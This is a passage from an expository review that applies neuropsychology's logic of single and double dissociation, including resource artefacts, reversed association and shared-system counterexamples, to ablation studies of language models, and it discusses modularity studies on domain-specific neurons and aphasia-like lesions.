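An ablation may also improve performance. Moore and colleagues advise against ever giving a causal interpretation to a link between brain damage and better performance in patients. Everyone in a typical study has a lesion somewhere, so people with damage on the right side will tend to have better language than the others simply because their left side is intact. Ablating a network avoids this problem because the experimenter compares the network with its own undamaged version. When removing the influence of the negative name movers raises the logit difference, those heads really were working against the right answer on those sentences. But calling them error-producing heads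 would repeat the mistake about the radio. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident, which would reduce the penalty for its mistakes during training. On sentences where the model almost always prefers the right name, an ablation can show only the harm this caution does, not its benefit.

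## The logic of double dissociation and its failures

Suppose ablating an attention head halves a model's score on one task and leaves its score on another almost unchanged. This pattern, in which damage impairs one task much more than another, is called a single dissociation. It shows that the ablation did not simply break the model, but not that the head is specialized for the first task, which may just be harder. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with patients and proposed a remedy, the double dissociation, whose value they have disputed ever since.

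### Why one dissociation is not enough

Damage that impairs one ability and spares another does not show that the damaged region serves the impaired ability in particular. Hans-Lukas Teuber made this point in 1955, as Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*. People with damage to both temporal lobes have trouble telling things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if they can still do so by touch, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with vision the more vulnerable of the two. Karl Lashley had shown how this could happen in rats, which had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. Tim Shallice gave another example in 1988, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose separate brain systems for the two, since rare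 words are harder to read.

Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with damage elsewhere and the opposite pattern, with touch impaired and vision intact. If vision were just the more fragile ability, damage severe enough to impair touch should have impaired vision too. Two cases of damage with opposite single dissociations on the same two tasks form a double dissociation, which Teuber said was needed for "conclusive proof". Later cognitive neuropsychologists still required the opposite patterns but no longer required the lesions to be in different places, because they wanted to identify the parts of the mind rather than their locations. Ablation studies usually meet Teuber's original condition because the experimenter chooses the sites.

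A crossed pattern of deficits in two patients changed psychologists' theories of memory. In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM, whose surgeon had removed parts of both temporal lobes, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fits the theory, because long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Shallice, he replied that it was theoretically impossible. The case did contradict the theory of the time, and psychologists came to favour theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

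The best-known double dissociation in reading is between irregular words and non-words. Irregular words such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint", cannot be sounded out by the usual rules. Non-words such as "wint" can be, but no reader has them stored in memory. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient, KT, who read 100% of non-words and regular words but only 47% of irregular words, a pattern called surface dyslexia. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words, which is phonological dyslexia. Dual-route theorists propose that one part of the mind stores known words and another applies spelling rules. On this account, KT has damage to the first part and WB to the second. Other theorists have explained the same data with parts that work one after the other, so the scores do not establish how the parts are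 arranged.

### One resource and two curves

Shallice showed that even two opposite dissociations can arise without separate parts. All it takes is two tasks that draw differently on one shared resource, and he called the result a resource artefact. Invented numbers make this easy to follow. Let $r$ be the share of the resource that remains after damage. The score on Task 1 falls steadily as the resource shrinks, while Task 2 tolerates a good deal of damage and then collapses:

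$$T_1(r) = 100r, \qquad T_2(r) = \begin{cases} 100 & r \ge 0.7 \\ 250(r - 0.3) & 0.3 < r < 0.7 \\ 0 & r \le 0.3 \end{cases}$$

The two curves cross at $r = 0.5$, where both scores are 50. Now take one patient on each side of the crossing.

| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 70% | 70 | 100 |
| Patient B | 30% | 30 | 0 |

Patients A and B have damage to the same resource and differ only in how much of it they have lost. Yet Patient A scores 30 points higher on Task 2 than on Task 1, and Patient B scores 30 points higher on Task 1 than on Task 2. If the scores are plotted by patient, with one line for each task, the lines cross. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) give a similar example in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, with patients at 75% and 30% of capacity. They add that neuropsychologists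 often assume a straight-line relation between resource and performance, as in Task 1, although researchers on attention have found it fairly rare.

The telltale sign is that Patient B does worse than Patient A on both tasks. As long as losing more of the resource never improves performance, this must be so:

$$r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; T_1(r_A) \ge T_1(r_B) \;\text{ and }\; T_2(r_A) \ge T_2(r_B).$$

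Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. If patient A does better on one task and patient B does better on the other, no single resource of this kind can explain the result. KT and WB seem to show this pattern. KT was far better at non-words, and WB was probably better at irregular words, though WB's 90% score covers real words of all kinds, not only irregular ones.

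Davies points out that the data may still come from one resource with two levels of damage even if we require each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other. Suppose the normal range on a task begins at 70, and one patient scores 69 and the other 71. The first counts as impaired and the second as normal, but the two may not really differ.

The same artefact could appear in a neural network if an experimenter deleted a random 30% of a layer's neurons in one run and 70% in another. So besides having opposite weaknesses, each ablated model has to outperform the other on one of the tasks.

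### Reversed association

Shallice's comparison works only if more of the resource helps both tasks, or at least harms neither. Suppose instead that readers differ only in how much they rely on sounding words out. Those who do it more will read non-words better and irregular words worse. Two readers at opposite ends of the scale would pass Shallice's test, although they differ in just one quantity.

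Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce a double dissociation, and proposed a stronger pattern, the reversed association. As Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) define it in *Beyond Existence*, scores on two tasks change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The conditions may be patients, lesions or experimental settings, and the two pairs may share a condition.

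To see why one process cannot produce this, let both scores depend on a single quantity $p$:

$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p).$$

If both functions are monotonic, meaning that each only rises or only falls as $p$ increases, then a graph of $t_2$ against $t_1$ must also only rise or only fall. It therefore cannot show a reversed association, which requires the graph to rise in one part and fall in another.

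A healthy person might score 95 on both tasks, one patient 20 and 80, and another patient 80 and 20. The scores move in opposite directions between the two patients, but together between the healthy person and either patient. This pattern is a reversed association, and it rules out the explanation based on sounding out, because no reader on that scale could be good at both tasks. The patients in the table above do not produce one, since neither score rises as the other falls. In an ablation study, the intact model can serve as the healthy comparison, so two ablations produce a reversed association if both score below the intact model on both tasks and each scores higher than the other on one task.

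The conclusion is only that more than one process is at work. Both tasks may use both processes. Kadlec and van Rooij also correct Dunn and Kirsner, who had claimed that the processes must be independent of each other. In their counterexample, the second process is completely determined by the first, as $p_2 = -p_1^2$, and the score on the first task is the sum of the two:

$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2.$$

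This score rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the second task's score rises with $p_1$ throughout, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association. A reversed association rules out this kind of dependence only if all the relations run in the same direction.

The assumption that the functions are monotonic is especially doubtful in neural networks, because more damage does not always lower the score. Removing the negative name mover heads from GPT-2 small, for example, can raise it. If an experimenter deletes heads one after another, the score may fall and then recover. To check for this, researchers can apply the damage in steps and plot the scores, instead of comparing the intact model with only one badly damaged version.

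### Declaring a dissociation from one patient's scores

Patients make more errors on some days than on others, and this variation alone can produce an apparent dissociation. Neuropsychologists call a dissociation "classical" if the patient is impaired on one task and within the normal range on the other, and "strong" if the patient is impaired on both, but much more on one. If a patient's true ability lies exactly at the cut-off for impairment on both tasks, each measured score is as likely to fall below it as above it. If the measurement errors are independent, one score will be below and the other above half the time, and the patient will seem to have a classical dissociation.

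Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients with exactly equal deficits on two tasks. In the worst case, 55.1% of them counted as showing a classical or a strong dissociation. Crawford and colleagues had earlier proposed also requiring a statistically significant gap between the patient's two scores, judged against the gaps found in healthy people. In the simulations, tests of this kind were generally poor to moderate at identifying the specific type of dissociation, classical or strong, but did better when either label counted as a success. Patients simulated with strong dissociations were usually classified as having classical ones, and Crawford and Garthwaite doubt that the distinction is useful in practice.

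*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and drops the requirement of a clear deficit on either task. Only a significant gap between performance on the two tasks is logically necessary, and simulations indicate that this simpler criterion detects more real dissociations. But Robert McIntosh has shown hard upper limits on the statistical power of comparisons between one patient and a control group.

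How unusual a gap is also depends on how closely the two tasks normally go together, so a modest gap between closely correlated tasks can be more unusual than a large gap between unrelated ones. Bates and colleagues examined 157 patients, most with damage to the left hemisphere, who had named pictured objects and actions. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 79 patients would be above average on one and below average on the other. The scores had a correlation of 0.84, and only 20 patients showed this pattern. None met a stricter definition, which required a score one standard deviation above average on one task and one below on the other. Yet when the researchers drew an ellipse that should contain 90% of patients given the correlation, ten fell outside it on one side or the other.

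Researchers can test an ablated model on thousands of prompts without fatigue affecting the scores, so noise is much less of a problem than it is with patients. They still have to decide how large a gap between task scores is unusual. Neuropsychologists compare a patient with healthy people, but the natural comparison for an ablated model is other ablations of similar size.

### Shared systems that dissociate

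Even a statistically flawless double dissociation may reveal little about how a system is organised. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that share almost all their machinery, but each also relies on one tiny part of its own. Destroying either part ruins the task that relies on it and spares the other, so the double dissociation can be as extreme as one likes. Chater compares this with food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

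Two of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads could doubly dissociate a pair of tasks even if both tasks use the other 142. A researcher who found this would learn something about those two heads but could not conclude that the model handles the tasks separately.

Chater then gives an example in which neither task has its own special part. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another has blisters from putting the shot. Both events use the whole hand and body, but they press on different places on the hand, so each athlete can still do the other's event. Shallice himself gave an example from vision, where the visual system does not have one unit for 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another for 15. Two people with blind spots in different places may still differ in that one sees well at 9 degrees but not at 15, while the other has the reverse problem.

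In a further example from Chater, the two tasks normally use the same parts to the same extent. People stand up to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit, and they use their dominant hand for both. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the other one but can no longer write properly, while someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a backup for a different part. Self-repair could cause two ablations in a language model to dissociate two tasks in the same way, though measuring direct effects in the intact model would help to expose this.

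Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, tried the inference on a system whose design they knew, a circuit of seven logic gates of the type that stores one bit in computer memory. The circuit performs two tasks: repetition, in which it passes on each incoming symbol, and rehearsal, in which it holds one symbol and ignores whatever comes next. Chater and Ganis worked out what would happen if they cut each wire in turn or damaged each gate, for example by fixing its output at 0 or 1. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both.

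Roughly speaking, one half of the circuit lets new input through or blocks it, and the other half holds the current value in a loop. Both tasks use both halves, so neither has its own part of the circuit. Someone who had only the figures above might instead draw a diagram with separate boxes for repetition and rehearsal and a switch to choose between them. That diagram would give them no reason to expect some of the errors. After one lesion, for example, the circuit repeated the opposite of every symbol it received.

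Chater and Ganis attribute the problem to the assumption that damage reduces the amount of some resource. A damaged two-input gate can turn into any of 16 gates, depending on how it breaks. Two kinds of damage may leave the gate with the same proportion of correct responses but affect the two tasks very differently. Similarly, zero and mean ablation of the same head can produce different deficits. But a seven-gate circuit is an extreme case, because the failure of almost any part has consequences. A system with thousands of parts might degrade more smoothly.

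### Small networks and large ones

A few early simulations produced double dissociations in artificial neural networks that were not designed with any division of labour, but those networks were tiny. In the mid-1990s, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested whether the effect would survive in larger networks, and concluded that larger networks without separate modules show only single dissociations.

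A network in Bullinaria's later review shows why. It has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units (the units between input and output) and 10 outputs. It learns 200 regular items, which follow one of two simple rules, and 20 irregular items with arbitrary answers. Because all items share the same weights, practice on one affects the others. In a similar network that learned to read, further training on "dint" improved performance on "tint", whereas training on "pint" worsened it. Regular items reinforce one another in this way, so the network learns them sooner and ends up with a wider margin before an answer becomes wrong. When Bullinaria removed connections at random, the margins shrank and the irregular items failed first. The damaged reading network behaved like patients with surface dyslexia, such as KT. Like these patients, it tended to give irregular words their regular pronunciation. Damage to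 a single-route network of this kind did not produce the opposite pattern, seen in WB.

Small networks can produce both patterns, and Bullinaria explains this with a contribution ratio. Each output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units. The contribution of hidden unit $j$ to output $i$ is its activation $a_j$ times the weight of the connection, $c_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$, and its ratio is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}.$$

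Suppose three units contribute 5, −3 and −1. The total is 1, so the first unit's contribution is five times the total. Removing that unit changes the total to −4 and reverses the answer. In Bullinaria's network, many contributions were much larger than the total when there were 30 hidden units, but very few were larger when there were 100. Losing a single unit in the smaller network could make almost any item fail, regular or irregular, so some lesions impaired the regular items more than the irregular ones. As Bullinaria and Chater added hidden units, these apparent double dissociations gradually became single ones. To be safe from this effect, a network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units required for the task.

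Bullinaria concludes that single units in the small networks had been acting as modules. A psychologist who uses a network as a stand-in for the brain can dismiss this as an artefact of the model's size. Interpretability researchers study the network itself, so if removing one unit reverses the answer, they cannot dismiss it in the same way. The ratio is still worth computing, and its equivalent in a transformer is a component's direct effect divided by the token's total score. If the ratio is large, the dissociation may reflect one influential component rather than a wider division of labour in the network.

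The rule that regular items survive damage longer can fail when irregular items appear more often in training. In 1993, Marchman found that irregular verbs withstood damage better than regular ones in a network that learned English past tenses, but the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria reproduced the effect by presenting some items 20 times as often as others. The network learned frequent irregular items sooner than rare regular ones and lost them later. He also reports that overall damage to a fully distributed network can produce a genuine double dissociation between these two kinds of items.

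Double dissociations thus imply modules only if the two sets of items are matched for frequency and similar factors. Such matching is difficult in human language because irregular words tend to be common. The same difficulty arises in comparing two abilities of a language model, since the training text is unlikely to have exercised both equally.

### When a lesion site counts as a module

David Plaut's 1995 paper "Double dissociation without modularity" presented a simulation. The human evidence came from two patients with opposite reading difficulties. CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and only 13% of abstract ones. Each patient was better than the other on one type of word, so different amounts of damage to a single resource cannot explain both patterns.

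Plaut's network read 40 words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds through layers of 10 hidden units. Other groups of 10 "clean-up" units moved an initial, approximate meaning or sound towards the correct one. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

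Both types of word use both sites, but concrete words, with their richer meanings, make more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depend more on the direct route from the letters. Davies describes the same possibility in general terms. If two tasks both use both parts of a system, but one places heavier demands on the first part and the other on the second, then partial damage to each part in turn gives a double dissociation, with a resource artefact at each site.

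Plaut took his result to show that a double dissociation does not require modules. Bullinaria accepts the result but sees no conflict with his own, because the two sites contribute differently to the two types of word. In his view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the sites modules. Definitions of a module differ widely. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to information from the rest of the mind, while Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the term and describing what the model does.

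This is good advice for an ablation study. Plaut's lesions support the claim that the network relies more on one site for abstract words and more on the other for concrete words. They don't establish that it has one part for abstract words and another for concrete words, but the difference in reliance is informative either way.

### Evidence rather than proof

Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise in all these ways but denies that this damages neuropsychology. He argues that the counterexamples show only that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate modules, and he finds little sign that neuropsychologists ever assumed it did. Shallice had complained in 1988 that explanations in terms of separate subsystems were being treated "as almost having the force of a logical inference". According to Davies, neuropsychology works by inference to the best explanation, like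 the rest of science. Researchers compare the available theories and favour the one that best accounts for all the evidence. He points out that reaction times do not prove theories either, yet nobody publishes papers dismissing them as evidence.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the argument from double dissociation depend on which rival explanations people have thought of. KF's case was powerful because psychologists had a definite theory that ruled it out. The same pattern would be much weaker evidence if the only alternative were a vague idea that everything is connected. Davies thinks artificial networks have been useful mainly as a source of further rival explanations. Chater's position is fairly close to this. He rejects double dissociation as a general principle but grants that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it.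 WB's pattern, for example, is a challenge for some network models of reading.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asks what patients' deficits could reveal if researchers eventually saw every possible pattern of deficits. He represents the mind as a graph in which signals travel from inputs through hidden parts to outputs. Brain damage deletes parts or connections, and a patient loses an ability if the damage breaks any pathway that ability needs. A method succeeds if it eventually settles on the right graph, even though the researcher may never know that it has.

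Suppose there are two inputs, a heard word and a written word, and two outputs, saying the word and writing it down. They give four abilities: repeating, reading aloud, taking dictation and copying. If all four pass through one central part and share their connections to it, no patient could lose only the ability to read aloud. Intact copying would show that the connection from the written word to the centre works, and intact repeating would show that the centre and its connection to speech work. Reading aloud needs nothing else, so a patient who had lost only this ability would show that it depends on something the other three do not use. Glymour proves that for a small set of candidate graphs like this one, researchers can always find the right graph by choosing the most restrictive one that allows every pattern seen so far. This method uses the full range of patterns among patients and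 gives double dissociations no special status.

Even so, some graphs remain indistinguishable. If several pathways lead to the same output, researchers cannot tell from any pattern of lost abilities whether the pathways join at an extra component before reaching it.

Inferring the correct graph becomes much harder once damage can be partial. If reading aloud relies on the central part more than the other three abilities do, mild damage there can abolish reading aloud and spare the others. The patient who seemed to prove that reading aloud depends on something the others don't now fits the simplest graph as well. Glymour concludes that even simple problems of this kind appear hopeless unless researchers know, for every part, which abilities rely on it most.

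Clinicians can seldom obtain that knowledge, because they cannot damage one part of a patient's brain gradually. Interpretability researchers can multiply a component's output by 0.9, then 0.8, and so on down to zero, and plot the scores on both tasks at each step. If one task fails after a small reduction and the other only after a large one, both depend on the component, but differently. Comparing them at a single level of damage could easily make the component look specific to one task.

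## Double dissociation tests in language models

An interpretability researcher can ablate one circuit after another in the same model and test every ablated version on the same tasks. A dissociation matrix arranges the results, with the ablated circuits in rows, the tasks in columns and the loss of performance in the cells. If $A_j$ is the accuracy on task $j$ and $C_i$ is the circuit that researchers have identified for task $i$, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

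$$D_{ij} = A_j(M) - A_j(M \setminus C_i),$$

where $M$ is the intact model. An invented example, in percentage points:

| Ablated circuit | Arithmetic | Grammar | Emotions | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Grammar | 3 | 26 | 2 | 25 |
| Emotions | 21 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Riddles | 2 | 1 | 3 | 27 |

The arithmetic and grammar circuits doubly dissociate their tasks, whether one compares the losses along the rows or down the columns.

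Ablating the emotions circuit lowers performance on every task by more than 20 points. Such widespread damage suggests either a bottleneck that all the tasks depend on or an ablation that was more severe than the others. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that an earlier search for "language neurons" ran into this problem. The search picked neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, so they are likely to show large differences in any such comparison. Even storing these neurons' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance.

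Performance on riddles falls uniformly whichever circuit is removed, which suggests that the task is fragile. The 27-point loss in the bottom right-hand corner of the table is therefore poor evidence that the riddles circuit is special.

Severity and fragility alone cannot produce a strong diagonal. Suppose every loss is the severity of the ablation times the fragility of the task:

$$D_{ij} = s_i f_j.$$

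The diagonal cell can be the largest in row $i$ only if task $i$ is more fragile than every other task, which can be true of only one task. But even a perfect diagonal is compatible with Chater's case, in which two tasks share nearly all their machinery and each also relies on one small part of its own.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, filled in such a matrix for 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition. Nobody has yet checked many of these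 tasks in human brain scans, so their assignment to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

Each problem comes in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table", for example, needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that scores all neurons at once. The score of neuron $i$ is

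$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the logit difference between the two answers. A high score requires a neuron that responds differently to the two versions and whose activation also affects the choice of answer.

In six openly available models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, the team selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain shared on average 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. A clustering method given only these overlaps recovered the domains fairly well.

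The ablations then tested whether the neurons for one task matter for another. While the model worked on a target problem, the researchers set the neurons selected for a different task to the values they would have had on the alternative version of the target problem. They did not test tasks against their own neurons, since ablating those was bound to harm performance, which left 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The difference appeared in every model.

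| Domain | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on tasks outside the domain | Loss on the domain's tasks from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within domains. If each domain counts equally, the average is 19.1. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating its neurons harmed social tasks more than other tasks, and harmed social tasks more than ablating other neurons did, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 and 0.15).

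As a check, the team calculated the overlap between tasks' neurons in GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of language problems, but in only 3% to 9% of problems in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. Tasks from the same domain shared 2.7 times as many neurons as tasks from different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio in GPT-2 fell to 1.6. So the prompts and method alone do not produce the four domains. The team did not repeat the ablations in GPT-2.

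### What the controls rule out

Unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain these results. The intact models' average accuracy ranged only from 81% to 85% across the four domains, and the team excluded tasks on which a model scored below 60%. Tasks with equal accuracy can still differ in robustness, as Bullinaria's regular and irregular items did, but the last column of the table shows that formal reasoning tasks are not just fragile. They lost 32.0 points without neurons from their own domain and only 1.9 without neurons from other domains.

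Han and colleagues did not match the ablations for severity. Every ablation in a given model removed the same number of neurons, but removing 2,000 neurons can do very different amounts of damage depending on which ones they are. Differences in severity are not enough to explain the overall pattern. In all four domains, the loss on the domain's own tasks exceeds the average loss elsewhere. If each loss were just the ablation's severity multiplied by the tested domain's fragility, the least fragile domain would have to be more fragile than the average of the others, which is impossible. The missing control matters more for comparisons between domains. The figures of 32.0 and 7.9 do not show that formal reasoning is more modular than social reasoning, since the neurons ablated for formal reasoning may have a stronger influence on the answer.

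Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out, because physical problems mention objects and materials while social ones mention people and feelings. The team measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing whole sentences with a separate language model. None of these measures recovered the four domains nearly as well as the neurons did. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, but this effect was much smaller when the team used whole-sentence similarity (a regression coefficient of 0.14, against 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures). These controls apply only to the overlaps, not to the ablations.

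The GPT-2 comparison is less helpful with vocabulary than it might seem. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that influence the choice between two answers. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so it may have had few such neurons, regardless of what the large models rely on.

A further problem is that the same contrast between original and alternative prompts served both to select the neurons and to ablate them. Leaving out the diagonal removes the most direct form of this circularity, but tasks within a domain often share a contrast. Three of the language tasks swap a singular word such as "this" for a plural one such as "these", and three of the four logic tasks swap "Which is right?" for "Which is wrong?". Ablating neurons that carry just one such distinction could cause losses across several tasks, even if the tasks had little else in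 common.

The ablation method also inflates the losses. The team acknowledges that replacing a neuron's value with its value on the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer. They repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the losses within domains fell from 5.6–32.9 points to 1.5–8.5 points. These were still significantly larger than the losses across domains, so the pattern holds, but the 25.9 points measure how far replacing these neurons' values can push the model towards the wrong answer rather than how much the model loses without them.

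The separation also weakens as the sets of neurons grow. When the sets contained the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, two tasks in the same domain shared 14.1% of their neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared 10.2%. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating these larger sets lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. This fits Chater's case of mostly shared machinery. Even the larger sets may leave out much of what the tasks share, because machinery that works the same way on both versions of a problem gets a low attribution score.

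These results are good evidence that the neurons with the most influence on the answer differ between domains, most clearly for language and formal reasoning, but they do not show that a model has four separate systems.

### A more mixed result for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues had asked a similar question about five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguished formal linguistic tasks, which concern grammar and the forms and meanings of words, from functional ones, which use language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. For each of ten tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit of connections between attention heads and MLPs with at least 85% faithfulness.

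Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little more with one another than with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, where 1 would mean identical circuits. If a model had one system for formal language, its circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the rest. Even two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country for a capital, had an overlap of only 0.43. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, but removing the connections that all circuits shared reduced the median overlap across all pairs only from 0.11 to 0.10.

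These figures are close to the 14.1% and 10.2% that Han and colleagues found with their largest sets of neurons. The two studies used different units, models and tasks, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how much of the network each team counted. A circuit that must reproduce 85% of the model's performance has to include more of the shared components than a list of the most influential neurons does. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. The circuit for subject–verb agreement had 0.71% of the model's connections on average and the one for naming an object's colour had 3.00%, so even if the larger contained all of the smaller, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

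The team then ran each task with another task's circuit. Each cell in this version of the matrix shows how much performance a circuit preserves when researchers corrupt everything outside it. A score of 1 matches the full model's performance, and 0 matches its performance with everything corrupted. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but 0.01 and 0.05 for the two combinations of a formal and a functional task. Clustering on these scores separated the formal tasks from the functional ones, and the separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single numbers in the components' outputs.

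So the circuits for formal tasks are more alike in what they can do than in which connections they contain. They could all share a few important connections, which would explain this. But a circuit that recovers 11% of another task's performance is a poor substitute for that task's own circuit, and the evidence for a single formal-language system in these models is weak.

### Matching lesions by severity

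To match lesions by severity, a researcher needs a measure of overall disruption that favours neither of the tasks under comparison. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, used the change in the model's next-token probabilities. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution and $P_i$ is the distribution after lesion $i$, the severity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

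$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t P_i(t \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_i(t \mid x)}{P(t \mid x)}\right].$$

The researcher then compares only lesions with similar values of $S_i$, or allows for $S_i$ in the statistics.

The study's question came from pure alexia, in which people can write but not read, and pure agraphia, in which they can read but not write. Saldaña Ulloa ablated one attention head, attention layer or MLP at a time in small language models and looked for lesions that impaired one ability more than the other. The reading score was how strongly the model favored the correct word over a competitor, and the writing score was how close the correct word came to being the model's top choice.

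To find selective lesions, the first index subtracted one kind of damage from the other for each lesion. This requires a common scale, which is hard to set when a few lesions do enormous damage. In GPT-2, the largest damage to writing was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of standardising the scores, including one based on lesions of similar severity. All three indices mostly tracked total damage (correlations between −0.88 and −0.97), so the most destructive lesions scored as "selective". Using ranks instead of raw damage solved this problem, but a difference in ranks cannot exceed 1. With several hundred lesions, the largest difference due to chance reached 0.96, so no real lesion could stand out.

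The other index asked whether damage to reading and writing went together across lesions of equal severity. It found correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 in three models. But the two scores share a term. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the log-probabilities of the correct word, the competitor and the model's top choice, then

$$\text{reading} = a - b, \qquad \text{writing} = a - c.$$

Suppose $a = -2$, $b = -5$ and $c = -1$, which gives scores of 3 and −1. A lesion that lowers $a$ to −3 and changes nothing else reduces both scores by 1, so the two abilities appear to fail together. Changes in $a$ accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to writing and 57% of the variation in damage to reading. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the shared term, the correlation fell to 0.13 or disappeared, depending on the method.

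Saldaña Ulloa withdrew both indices. The definitions also make one half of the double dissociation impossible when each word is a single token. If the correct word is the model's top choice, it also ranks above the competitor, so the model can never "write" a word that it fails to "read". Matching for severity could not have fixed this. The scores in different columns of a dissociation matrix must be able to change independently, which is easier when each task has its own prompts and answers, as in the study by Han and colleagues.

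### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Several research groups have instead compared the behaviour of damaged models with that of people with aphasia. For example, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026) lesioned groups of neurons in ordinary transformers and whole experts in mixture-of-experts models, where experts are sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. As its title indicates, the paper presents the resulting disorders as similar to clinical ones.

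*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of a person with aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It could recognise Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning) and broken machine output. The team ablated heads one by one, ranked them by the classifier's score, and then removed them together until the model's answer reached the target. Finally, they restored any heads whose removal was not needed for the effect.

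The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. Human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels in the models they checked. With 101 attention heads disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat began one story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

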